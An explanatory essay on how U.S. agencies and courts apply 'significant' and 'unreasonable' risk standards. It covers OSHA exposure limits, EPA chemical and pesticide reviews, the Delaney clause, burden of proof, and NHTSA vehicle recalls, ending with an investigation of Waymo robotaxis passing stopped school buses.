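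In a footnote, Brennan contrasted this with laws that use the phrase "unreasonable risk," such as the Consumer Product Safety Act. He wrote that Congress had used those words to signal "a generalized balancing of costs and benefits." A significant risk is therefore different from an unreasonable one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death may justify an expensive workplace limit, but under a balancing statute, the regulator must also consider the cost of removing the risk. The 2016 chemicals law moved EPA closer to OSHA's system.

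OSHA has since treated a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as a benchmark. The benchmark was useful in the D.C. Circuit's *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), which concerned silica, a mineral dust from sand, rock and concrete that scars the lungs. OSHA had cut the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic meter, half the old limit for general industry and a fifth of the old limit for construction. It estimated that silicosis would kill 11 in 1,000 workers at the old general-industry limit and 7 in 1,000 at the new one. For all noncancerous lung diseases, including silicosis, the figures were 85 and 44.

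Industry groups objected that one important study behind these figures had smoking histories for only half its workers, and they disputed OSHA's assumption that no safe level existed above the new limit. The D.C. Circuit accepted OSHA's answers on both points because the agency had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why it preferred some studies to others. The risks were also so far above the benchmark that moderate errors would not have changed the finding. Even if OSHA had overestimated silicosis deaths fivefold, the risk at the old limit would still have been about 2 in 1,000.

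The risk at OSHA's new silica limit is seven times its one-in-a-thousand benchmark, even counting only deaths from silicosis. OSHA therefore uses the benchmark to decide whether it may regulate, and feasibility to decide how strict to make the limit.

### Limits for 428 substances at once

Making a separate finding for each substance takes a lot of work. By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for particular substances, and most of its roughly 425 other limits dated from 1971. To catch up, it issued a single rule in January 1989 that lowered 212 limits, created 164 and left 52 unchanged. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

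Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, both sued. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, vacated the entire rule in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*. Judge Fay agreed that OSHA could regulate many substances together, but wrote that each limit needed its own supporting evidence. OSHA had hardly ever estimated the risk from an individual substance. It seemed to rely on one study for bismuth telluride, a compound used in electronics, and that study found almost no effects in animals at several times the new limit. It cited no study at all for aluminum welding fumes.

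Some of the limits were apparently too weak. OSHA calculated that 3.7 of every 1,000 workers exposed to carbon tetrachloride would die at the new limit, and 40 of every 1,000 exposed to vinyl bromide. It called both risks significant, but its only explanation for not setting stricter limits was that it did not have time to analyze each substance in detail. The court rejected these limits too, because a lack of time did not show that stricter ones were infeasible.

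The court also criticized OSHA's safety factors. Scientists often take the highest dose that caused no harm in a study and divide it by 10 or 100 to allow for uncertainty. OSHA had apparently done this for many of the substances but had not explained how it chose the divisor. Fay thought the method resembled the assumption the Supreme Court had rejected for benzene, because OSHA was setting limits below the level at which it had evidence of harm without showing what was wrong with that evidence.

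The ruling follows from the benzene decision, but it struck down every limit because OSHA could not divide its total of 683 deaths a year among the substances. That total is slightly more than the 642 deaths a year OSHA later expected the silica rule to prevent. A court could have kept the better-supported limits and sent the rest back to the agency, though Fay believed the same faults affected the whole rule. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) revoked the new limits and restored the old ones. The agency has updated only a few since.

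### EPA's two calculations

EPA's chemical evaluations generally use one calculation for cancer and another for most other kinds of harm. The cancer benchmark came from the agency's other programs. In a 1989 rule on benzene in outdoor air, EPA said it would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person and would try to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. EPA adopted the same range for its toxic waste cleanup program a year later.

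To estimate the risk, EPA multiplies a person's average exposure over a lifetime by the chemical's "unit risk," the added chance of cancer for each unit of exposure. Suppose a solvent has a unit risk of 2 in a million for each microgram per cubic meter. A worker breathes 500 micrograms per cubic meter for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years of a 78-year life. Averaged over that whole life, the exposure is

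500 × (8/24) × (250/365) × (40/78) ≈ 59 micrograms per cubic meter

and the added risk of cancer is

59 × 0.000002 ≈ 0.000118, or about 1 in 8,500

This risk is slightly above 1 in 10,000, the benchmark EPA usually applies to workers, so EPA would treat the exposure as a concern. It is about an eighth of the level that OSHA would clearly call significant. For consumers, EPA has often used a benchmark of 1 in a million, and the same risk would be more than 100 times that level.

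For harm such as liver damage, EPA calculates a margin of exposure, which is a dose that caused little or no harm in a study divided by the dose that people actually receive. Suppose rats show no liver damage at 300 milligrams of a chemical per cubic meter, and workers breathe 5 milligrams over similar hours:

300 ÷ 5 = 60

EPA compares the result with a benchmark, which it calculates by multiplying uncertainty factors. It might use a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, for a benchmark of 100. A margin of 60 would then be too small, and employers would have to reduce the exposure to 3 milligrams to reach 100. If the rats had shown slight damage even at the lowest dose, EPA might add a third factor of up to 10.

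A margin of 60 is not a probability of illness, so an agency can't use it as P in the Hand formula or use it alone to estimate how many illnesses a rule would prevent. Its advantage is that EPA needs only one usable dose from a study, not a curve showing how risk changes with exposure. EPA normally explains each uncertainty factor, which answers part of the Eleventh Circuit's criticism of OSHA. Those explanations don't fully answer the deeper objection that a safety factor allows for missing evidence but can't show how large the risk is.

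EPA has said that its benchmarks are not bright lines, and its evaluations have applied them that way. In its 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride, EPA often had no separate measurements for employees who worked near the solvent without handling it. It assessed these employees using the typical exposure of those who handled the solvent, rather than the highest exposures. A high-end estimate beyond the benchmark therefore did not automatically lead to a finding of unreasonable risk for employees who only worked nearby.

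In its evaluation of trichloroethylene the same year, EPA calculated margins for heart defects in fetuses, which appeared at the lowest doses, but based its finding on damage to the immune system. Both harms led to a finding of unreasonable risk for most uses, but the level of exposure considered safe differs greatly depending on which harm is used.

The agency went further in its 2024 draft evaluation of formaldehyde, which comes from natural sources and car exhaust as well as factories. It estimated cancer risks above 1 in a million for people living near some factories, yet provisionally concluded that outdoor air did not contribute to the unreasonable risk. One reason was that the estimated concentrations fell within the range air monitors already recorded. This reason is weak by itself, since a common exposure can still be dangerous. But under a strict cutoff of 1 in a million, even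 ordinary outdoor air would have been an unreasonable risk in much of the country, and EPA can't remove most of that formaldehyde by regulating factories.

### The Delaney clause

Congress took a very different approach to additives that cause cancer. The Delaney clause has barred them from food since 1958, and Congress passed a similar clause for color additives in 1960. Cooper, who was the Food and Drug Administration's chief counsel in the late 1970s, counts three such clauses in the food and drug law in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. He says the agency had grown steadily more confident in estimating risks numerically.

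In 1986 the FDA tried to use such estimates to get around the color additive clause. It approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, hair or nails, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 9 million for the red dye and 1 in 19 billion for the orange. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and proposed to treat any lifetime risk below 1 in a million as too small for the clause to cover.

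Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won. Judge Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, accepted that the risks were trivial. He noted that a person would run a 1-in-a-million lifetime risk by eating one peanut every 250 days, if each contained the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a natural mold toxin. The risk from the orange dye was about 19,000 times smaller. But under the clause, a color additive "shall be deemed unsafe" if the FDA found that it caused cancer "in man or animal," and the FDA had made that finding.

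The FDA relied on the principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles, which courts usually assume Congress accepts. Williams concluded "with some reluctance" that Congress had not accepted it here. The statute required the FDA to consider probable exposure and other factors for every other danger from dyes, but gave it no discretion over cancer once the tests were positive. Some members of Congress thought the country could easily do without a few lipstick colors, and Arthur Flemming, the health secretary in 1960, had told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen.

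Williams acknowledged the drawbacks in his opinion. A manufacturer that could not use a dye with a 1-in-20-million risk of cancer could legally switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other fatal illness. Williams thought the FDA should take such problems to Congress. In 1996 Congress addressed a related one by removing pesticide residues from the food additive clause. It left the ban on cancer-causing additives in place, and in January 2025 the FDA used that ban to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food. The dye causes cancer in male rats through a process that, according to the FDA, does not occur in people.

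### Why some numbers held up

The table ranks the risks from these cases by size. The benzene figure is the estimate calculated above from industry testimony, and the figures for the last three substances are the risks that would remain under OSHA's new limits.

| Risk over a lifetime or career | Source | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 19 billion | Orange No. 17 in cosmetics | Rejected the approval |
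| 1 in 9 million | Red No. 19 in cosmetics | Rejected the approval |
| About 1 in 2,000 | Benzene at existing exposures | Struck down a stricter limit |
| 3.7 in 1,000 | Carbon tetrachloride | Struck down the limit |
| 7 in 1,000 | Silica (deaths from silicosis) | Upheld the limit |
| 40 in 1,000 | Vinyl bromide | Struck down the limit |

Differences between the statutes mostly explain why a dye with almost no risk was illegal while a silica limit that leaves a much larger risk was lawful. Congress had chosen zero for dyes that cause cancer, so the FDA could not substitute a risk of 1 in a million, however sensible that number was. Congress had chosen no number for workplaces, so OSHA was free to adopt one.

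The one-in-a-thousand benchmark probably helped OSHA the most. The justices had offered it only as an example, but OSHA turned it into a regular test that judges could recognize. It also gave OSHA a stated level of risk to compare its evidence against, which EPA lacked in the 1991 asbestos case. EPA's cancer range serves a similar purpose, but EPA chose the range itself and applies it less consistently, so a challenger can more easily question why the agency picked a particular point. No benchmark can make up for a rule's other weaknesses, as the fate of EPA's methylene chloride rule showed.

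The reliability of these numbers depended on the data behind them. OSHA could estimate the risks of cotton dust and silica because researchers had studied large groups of workers whose exposures they could measure or reconstruct. For benzene, OSHA had few cases at the relevant dose, and for most of the 428 substances it made no estimate. EPA's margin of exposure requires less data, but a study must still have found a dose that does little or no harm.

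The Delaney clause required the least data of all. The FDA needed only an appropriate test in which an additive caused cancer in animals, and did not have to estimate the danger to people. Congress could make the rule this simple because it had decided in advance to rule against the manufacturer when scientists could not identify a safe dose.

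## How much depends on who carries the burden of proof?

Most safety laws have no Delaney clause to settle doubtful cases in advance, so the outcome depends partly on which side carries the burden of proof. EPA's pesticide and chemicals laws both concern "unreasonable" risks, but a pesticide maker must show that its product is safe enough, while EPA must build the case against an industrial chemical already on sale. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had restricted only five of these chemicals or groups of chemicals, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. The burden of proof was one of several reasons for the low number.

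### Evidence needed to get evidence

The original TSCA let EPA make companies test a chemical, but only through a formal rule. EPA first had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk," that existing data were insufficient, and that testing was necessary. Since nobody had tested most chemicals, EPA often lacked the evidence of danger it needed to require testing.

EPA could avoid part of this circle by showing that companies made a chemical in substantial quantities and that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The Fifth Circuit generally upheld a rule of this kind for cumene, an industrial chemical, according to ELR's summary of *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). But EPA seldom had good exposure data either. To assess exposure fully, it had to know how many people came into contact with a chemical, in what way, in what amounts and for how long, and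 it had to estimate most of this.

In one case, the industry's main trade association disputed the risk of workers being exposed to 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that factories use up in making metal soaps and other industrial products. Animal studies of EHA and similar chemicals suggested that it might damage the liver and cause birth defects. Consumers never came into contact with it, but about 400 workers handled more than 20 million pounds a year, and EPA thought some of them might spill it on their skin. The association commissioned a survey to show that these workers wore gloves. EPA criticized the survey's methods and pointed out that no federal rule required gloves.

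In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (Wald, 1988), the association argued that EPA could order tests only if an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Chief Judge Wald reasoned that EPA could restrict a chemical if it "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, so "may present," the standard for ordering tests, had to mean something weaker. A House report had made a similar point: if EPA could already show the risk, it should regulate the chemical instead of testing it. EPA therefore needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis," though not a mere hunch, for suspecting that the chemical was toxic enough, and exposure great enough, to create an unreasonable risk.

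The difference between the two tests can be large. Suppose each of 100 untested chemicals has a 10 percent chance of posing an unreasonable risk, so that about ten of them do. EPA could not order a study of any of them under the association's test, but it could order studies of all 100 under Wald's, provided it had some evidence for the 10 percent estimate.

The court also let EPA infer exposure from the way companies handled a chemical, without documenting any spills. Even one brief exposure could justify testing if a single dose might harm a fetus. EPA still had to meet the substantial evidence standard, but its evidence had to show "doubt and uncertainty," a phrase Wald took from an earlier case, rather than prove harm.

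Wald deferred to EPA's reading under *Chevron*. Even without that deference, a court today would probably reach the same result because of the contrast between "may present" and "presents."

The ruling did little to speed up testing. A committee of government scientists had recommended EHA for testing in May 1984. EPA issued its rule in November 1986, and the companies delivered the last results in June 1988, four months before the court ruled. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since Congress passed the act. By 2005 the agency had required tests of 185 chemicals, and each rule took 2 to 10 years. At that pace, about seven chemicals a year, covering the 62,000 chemicals would have taken more than 8,000 years.

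Having to write a rule for each chemical was therefore a serious obstacle even after the court had lowered the burden of proof. EPA got more data by asking companies to provide it voluntarily. In 1998 it looked for six basic kinds of safety data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts, and found all six for only 7 percent and none for 43 percent. It then persuaded companies to supply data for most of these chemicals, though they declined for about 300.

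In 2016 Congress allowed EPA to order tests without issuing a rule and, for chemicals already under review, without first finding that they might be dangerous. EPA planned to issue 75 orders a year, according to *Vinyl Institute Inc. v EPA Amicus Brief* (2024), which supported an industry challenge to one of them. The brief argued that EPA's explanations were conclusory and that the agency had not shown the tests were necessary. The D.C. Circuit vacated the disputed order in July 2024 because EPA had defended it partly with material that was not in the public record. Even when EPA does not have to find that a chemical might be dangerous, it still has to explain publicly why it needs a test.

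### Pesticides and the manufacturer's burden

A company can't sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA registers it. Until Congress abolished the practice in 1964, a company whose application failed could insist on registration "under protest" and sell the product anyway. The government then had to prove that the product broke the law. Courts have since held that the manufacturer carries the burden of proof for as long as the pesticide is registered.

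EPA tested how far that burden went with heptachlor and chlordane, two insecticides used on corn, lawns and household pests. In November 1974 the agency announced plans to cancel most of their registrations because the insecticides might cause cancer. The cancellation hearings were likely to take years, so in July 1975 EPA's head, Russell Train, moved to suspend most uses in the meantime. Velsicol, the only manufacturer, demanded a hearing on the suspension.

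The hearing judge recommended against suspension. He was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the pesticides were "conclusively" carcinogens in laboratory animals. Train overruled him twelve days later, reasoning that the law required a probable danger, not a conclusive one. The suspension process took less than five months.

Velsicol and the Department of Agriculture sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension. Judge Leventhal (1977) explained in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that EPA had to present an initial case, and Velsicol then had to persuade the agency that the pesticides were safe enough. EPA's case consisted of six studies in mice and rats, along with surveys that found residues in the body fat of more than 90 percent of Americans.

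Velsicol objected that the animals had eaten chlordane, whereas people who sprayed it on their lawns mostly inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin. Leventhal replied that once EPA had shown a hazard by one route, the company had to show that exposure by the other routes was harmless. Velsicol had not offered even a theory of why it might be.

The company's burden of proof mattered most in judging the pesticides' benefits. EPA suspended a number of crop uses simply because nobody had submitted enough evidence that the pesticides were worth using on those crops. Leventhal wrote that this left the agency "nothing to weigh" except the evidence of danger. EPA did let farmers keep using the pesticides on strawberries, pineapples and a few other crops, where it found the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. In the asbestos case, by contrast, gaps in the evidence about milder measures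 counted against EPA.

Velsicol asked for a rehearing, arguing that the Administrative Procedure Act places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order. Leventhal answered that "burden of proof" in the act meant only the burden of producing evidence, and that in any case Congress had assigned the burden differently for pesticides in 1964. In his view, Congress had made clear that "the public was not to bear the risk of uncertainty." The Supreme Court rejected his narrow reading of the act in an unrelated case in 1994, so the decision now depends on his argument about the pesticide law.

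The Consumer Product Safety Commission also relied on tumors in rodents for its foam insulation ban a few years later, and lost because it lacked a reliable estimate of the risk. The D.C. Circuit did not ask EPA for such an estimate. But EPA also had six animal studies instead of one, had found the pesticides in nearly everyone, and was imposing a temporary measure. It might have won even if it had carried the burden of proof, though probably not for the crops on which it had no evidence of benefits.

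### New chemicals before and after 2016

Since 1979, a company that wants to make a new chemical has had to notify EPA at least 90 days in advance. Under the original TSCA, it could start production when the 90 days ended unless EPA acted. EPA made formal decisions on only about a fifth of the notices, so a chemical could usually enter the market without one.

Only about 15 percent of notices contained any health or safety data. The law did not require companies to run tests, some of which took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. EPA had to predict toxicity mostly by comparing a new molecule with similar ones already tested. If it lacked enough information and thought the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, it could restrict production until the company supplied data. In judging whether a risk was unreasonable, EPA also weighed possible safeguards and the chemical's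 benefits to industry and the public.

Yet EPA restricted new chemicals far more often than existing ones. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. Companies withdrew about 1,600 of their notices, sometimes after EPA told them it planned to impose controls. Companies often gave up when they were unsure of recovering the cost of testing. EPA issued orders for another 1,200 chemicals, and for about 570 it required companies to notify it again before any significant new use.

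Since the 2016 act, a company can no longer begin production just because EPA has not objected. If EPA finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk," the company may begin production. If EPA finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or that it lacks the information to judge, it must restrict the chemical or block it until the company supplies more data. EPA may no longer consider costs when it makes this finding. Inconclusive evidence now works against the company, although the statute does not say that the company must prove its chemical safe.

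Reviews became much slower. The table uses figures for ordinary new-chemical notices from GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

| Year EPA finished the review | Reviews | Within 90 days | More than 180 days | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 12% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 27% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 82% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 55% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 42% |
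| January to May 2022 | 20 | 0% | 90% | 20% |

One in ten of the notices EPA received in 2018 was still under review in May 2022. EPA denies missing its deadlines, because in nearly every case the company agreed to suspend the review period. That consent may not mean much, since a company that refuses still can't start production without a finding from EPA. EPA blamed the delays on a shortage of money and staff. In June 2022, its new chemicals division had only two specialists in assessing risks to human health.

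Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who represents an industry coalition, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the main problem is how EPA reads the statute. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), he said EPA finds that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk whenever its hazard is not low, however unlikely the harm. EPA restricted one client's biodegradable laundry ingredient because it might harm aquatic life. Engler said pollution from the known processing site would exceed EPA's level of concern only if the site handled seven times the ingredient's entire annual production.

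A restriction can hurt sales even if it permits everything the company planned to do. Customers have to keep records to show that they comply, and a missing record can bring a fine of nearly $50,000 a day, so many buy an older chemical instead. Companies submitted at least 600 notices a year before 2016 but only 156 in fiscal year 2025. The number of new chemicals that companies began making or importing fell from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025. The older chemicals still in use may be more dangerous than the new ones that would have replaced them, as an EPA official has also acknowledged.

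An environmental health group told GAO that speed is the wrong measure, because Congress wanted EPA to evaluate chemicals thoroughly before anyone sold them. It said companies could shorten reviews by sending complete information at the start. EPA examined 94 cases it had to rework and also found that late information could add months to a review. Engler replied that even notices with extensive test data wait in the queue, and that companies have little reason to pay for tests that will not prevent a restriction.

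Engler's point about testing is sound, because a burden of proof gives a company no incentive to produce data if it will face restrictions whatever the results. The fall in notices is harder to interpret, partly because EPA raised its standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000 in 2018 and to $37,000 in 2024, which probably discouraged some companies. Engler also says that some companies now launch products abroad, including in the European Union, where they must supply safety data on most chemicals they sell in quantity. If so, unpredictable reviews and the stigma of a restriction may deter companies more than having to supply evidence.

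Outcomes also varied widely under the same statute. By GAO's figures, EPA allowed 12 percent of new chemicals without restrictions in 2017 and 82 percent in 2019. Engler counts restrictions "of some kind" in 81 percent of the 2019 decisions, probably because he includes limits on future uses that EPA attached to approvals. EPA's policy may therefore have changed less than GAO's figures suggest, but the agency clearly has a lot of room to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

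### Emergency powers

Ordinary rulemaking takes years, so Congress gave both agencies powers to act faster against urgent dangers. The laws differ in whether the agency can act on its own or must first persuade a judge.

| Law | Who decides | What the agency must show | How long the measure lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | A federal court, at the Commission's request | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | As long as the court orders |
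| Chemicals (TSCA) | A federal court, at EPA's request | An imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury, likely to occur before an ordinary rule could prevent it | As long as the court orders |
| Pesticides, ordinary suspension | EPA, after a hearing if the manufacturer wants one | Likely unreasonable harm while the cancellation case continues | Until the cancellation case ends |
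| Pesticides, emergency suspension | EPA, before any hearing | The same danger, and no time for a hearing | Until EPA decides on an ordinary suspension, but only 90 days if it has not moved to cancel |

The pesticide procedure has short deadlines. According to EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk*, manufacturers had five days to request a hearing, which could last 40 hearing days, or 50 if necessary. The hearing judge then had 10 days to make a recommendation, and EPA Administrator Train had 7 more to decide. A Justice Department brief notes that only a registrant can demand a hearing. If none does, the suspension takes effect and no court may review it.

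A pesticide hazard can be "imminent" even when the harm might not appear for decades, as with cancer in the aldrin and dieldrin case and the chlordane case. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension of aldrin and dieldrin, it required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm, according to ELR's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975). The judges looked at whether dangerous exposure would continue during the year or two that a full cancellation case would take.

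EPA has suspended pesticides in this way only occasionally, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. It has used the emergency version only a few times, including against the weed killers 2,4,5-T in 1979 and dinoseb in 1986. In August 2024 it suspended another weed killer, DCPA, because of the danger to fetuses, and said it had not taken such a step in almost 40 years. The manufacturer gave up its DCPA registrations within weeks.

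The Consumer Product Safety Commission has also rarely gone to court. It sued makers of aluminum house wiring in 1977, but the case became caught up in a dispute over whether wiring inside a wall counts as a consumer product. A suit over all-terrain vehicles, filed in December 1987, worked better. The manufacturers settled within months and agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models. EPA appears to have hardly used its equivalent power over chemicals.

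Having to convince a judge probably discourages both agencies, but they also have easier options. The Commission can usually negotiate a recall. EPA can issue its own orders for new chemicals, and in 1984 it used rules that took effect immediately to control four chemicals that could form a carcinogen in metalworking fluids. EPA has no comparably quick way to ban a chemical already on sale.

### What else differs

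The share of products that agencies restrict or companies abandon tends to be higher where inconclusive evidence counts against the company. The pesticide figures in the last row come from EPA's review, completed in 2008, of products first registered before November 1984.

| Products | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals, 1979–2005 | EPA | 5 chemicals or groups restricted, out of about 62,000 chemicals (0.01%) |
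| New chemicals, 1979–2005 | EPA | Some action on about 3,500 of 32,000 (11%) |
| New chemicals, June 2016–May 2022 | The company | 668 of 1,201 restricted or held back (56%) |
| Older pesticides, reviewed by 2008 | The company | Companies dropped 229 of 613 groups (37%) |

Factors other than the burden of proof affect these percentages. Pesticides are designed to be poisonous, while many industrial chemicals are fairly harmless. Companies no longer make or import many of the industrial chemicals on EPA's list. Some companies dropped old pesticides because sales were too low to justify new studies and fees. A restriction on a new chemical may require only gloves, whereas the asbestos rule would have ended whole product lines. EPA also had to meet the "least burdensome" requirement when it restricted an existing chemical, but not when it issued an order against a new one.

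The first two rows are the most useful to compare, because the same agency was applying the same phrase under the same law, and in both cases the company could go ahead if EPA did nothing. EPA still acted on new chemicals more than a thousand times as often as on existing ones, partly because it could issue an order for a new chemical on weaker evidence, that it "may present" a risk. The companies' incentives also differed. A manufacturer with an established product could keep selling it while EPA gathered evidence and fought in court. A company with a new product wanted to begin production, and had little reason to pay for a lawsuit over a chemical that had not yet earned anything.

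The 2016 change in the burden of proof probably had an effect of its own, since the share of new chemicals that were restricted rose from about a tenth to more than half. But Congress also told EPA to ignore costs and to consider reasonably foreseeable uses that the company did not intend. Either of these instructions would have led to more restrictions even if the burden of proof had stayed the same.

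Making the manufacturer prove safety can accomplish little when the product stays on the market in the meantime, as the weed killer DCPA did. In 2013 EPA ordered its manufacturer to supply more than 20 studies. One of them, on how DCPA affects the thyroid before and after birth, was due in January 2016, but the company delivered it in August 2022. EPA took another two years to issue its emergency order. For most of the eleven years between the two orders, the manufacturer kept selling DCPA without having proved that it was safe enough.

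## How does the standard work in recalls and damages suits?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can apply the "unreasonable risk" standard to a single model of car without writing a rule first. Under the 1966 vehicle safety act, a manufacturer that discovers a safety-related defect must notify owners, and since 1974 it has also had to fix the defect free of charge. A defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries. Courts make a similar judgment in damages suits over badly designed products, but an injured person has to bring the case.

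If a manufacturer refuses to recall a car, NHTSA can order a recall but must sue to enforce the order. The judge holds a full trial instead of reviewing the agency's record. The government must prove that the car more likely than not has a defect, and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA therefore gets less deference than an agency defending a rule, but it doesn't have to prepare a cost-benefit analysis or show that milder measures would fail.

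### Three cases against General Motors

General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years with a type of wheel that sometimes broke without warning. After the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident in 1968, GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, especially with campers. It agreed to replace the wheels on trucks with campers or other special bodies, but refused to obey an order to notify the other owners. The government went to court with sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. The government's statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503 failures, or about one for every 540 wheels.

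In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, known as *Wheels*, Leventhal (1975) held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation." A "significant" number need only be more than trivial, and depends on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer should expect, but a part that simply wears out with age is not defective. Leventhal rejected both the trial judge's view that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause, and GM's argument that only failures within its stated load limits counted.

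The government did not have to explain why a part broke if the part was meant to last as long as the truck. Once the government had shown enough failures, GM had to prove that owners had abused their trucks in ways it could not have foreseen. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for trial on that point because some owners had described serious overloading. One truck and its load weighed 9,700 pounds, while GM rated these trucks for at most 6,700. But GM had attached a plate to every truck giving the maximum as 7,500 pounds, and a 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper.

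Nobody in *Wheels* disputed that a broken wheel was dangerous, so the court did not have to decide when a risk becomes unreasonable. But Leventhal wrote that Congress had chosen the word "unreasonable" to signal a "commonsense" balance of safety and cost. He cited Senator Warren Magnuson, who had told a 1966 hearing that a statute could not spell out what was reasonable.

The question came up two years later in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), or *Pitman Arms*. A pitman arm is a steering part, and if it breaks, the driver can't steer. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for its 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, about six times as many as for the models just before or after. It conceded the defect but argued that the arms broke only during parking and other slow maneuvers. No one had documented an injury or death. GM's expert predicted about 250 more failures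 in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road, with two injuries and less than a 1 percent chance of a death.

GM won at trial, but the appeals court reversed in a single paragraph. The majority held that three undisputed facts were enough to prove the government's case: GM had sold an unusual number of replacement arms, arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers had lost control when that happened. The judges did not estimate how many people would be hurt or discuss the cost of a recall.

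Leventhal, who dissented in part, wanted to apply the common-sense balance he had described in *Wheels*. He would have presumed that a widespread failure of a vital part was an unreasonable risk, but would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless. He still found GM's evidence inadequate. The company's expert had worked from 64 confirmed failures in GM's files, including two that had led to minor accidents, although replacement sales suggested thousands of failures. GM had also excluded 19 accidents because it could not confirm that a pitman arm had caused them.

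Leventhal's approach is closer to what Congress described, but the majority's shortcut cost GM little in this case. The duty to make free repairs came too late to apply to these Cadillacs, so GM only had to warn the owners and perhaps pay a penalty. Under the Hand formula, even a low probability of injury could justify so small a burden. Later in 1977 the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of GM carburetors that could cause engine fires, holding that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be too many.

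The government lost the third case, which concerned the brakes of GM's 1980 "X-cars." NHTSA believed that the rear wheels locked too early and sent the cars into a spin. It had more than 4,000 complaints, and twelve drivers testified at trial. Starr (1988), in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, upheld the verdict for GM. He reasoned that a broken wheel is itself evidence that something is wrong with a truck, but any car can skid if the driver brakes too hard or the road is slippery. The government therefore had to prove that the X-cars skidded when a sound car would not have.

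The drivers could not establish that, because they had no way to judge how much the road had contributed. More than 80 percent of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. NHTSA and GM had together tested 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars, and found that the X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels. NHTSA had also damaged its evidence by giving television networks a film of an X-car spinning out without explaining that the driver had made it skid on purpose. GM and the agency received more complaints in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years.

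Starr ruled only on whether the cars had a defect. In the trial decision, *United States v. General Motors Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1987), Judge Jackson had also found that any risk from the cars was reasonable, partly because X-cars had fewer accidents than competing models. NHTSA objected that driver error causes so many accidents that overall statistics would hide a rare defect. Starr called the agency's arguments "substantial" and left them for another case.

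The loss probably made NHTSA more cautious. GAO later found that the agency had closed one investigation because it lost a federal appeal, apparently this one, and three others because they were similar to the first.

### Robotaxis and school buses

In guidance on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) said it would apply these cases to software, which it considers motor vehicle equipment. If engineers know the cause of a hazard, the agency regards the software as defective even if it has never failed on the road. That goes beyond *Wheels*, in which the government had evidence of hundreds of failures and didn't need to know the cause. The guidance is not a binding rule, but it would let NHTSA act before anyone is hurt.

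NHTSA has since investigated Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for driving past stopped school buses. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing, then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on October 17. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency had one media report and no reported crashes or injuries. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

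Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin, Texas. She asked whether the company would stop operating when children were traveling to and from school, and whether it planned a recall. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) then demanded video of every incident, the software version involved and an explanation of each decision the system had made. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not answer fully.

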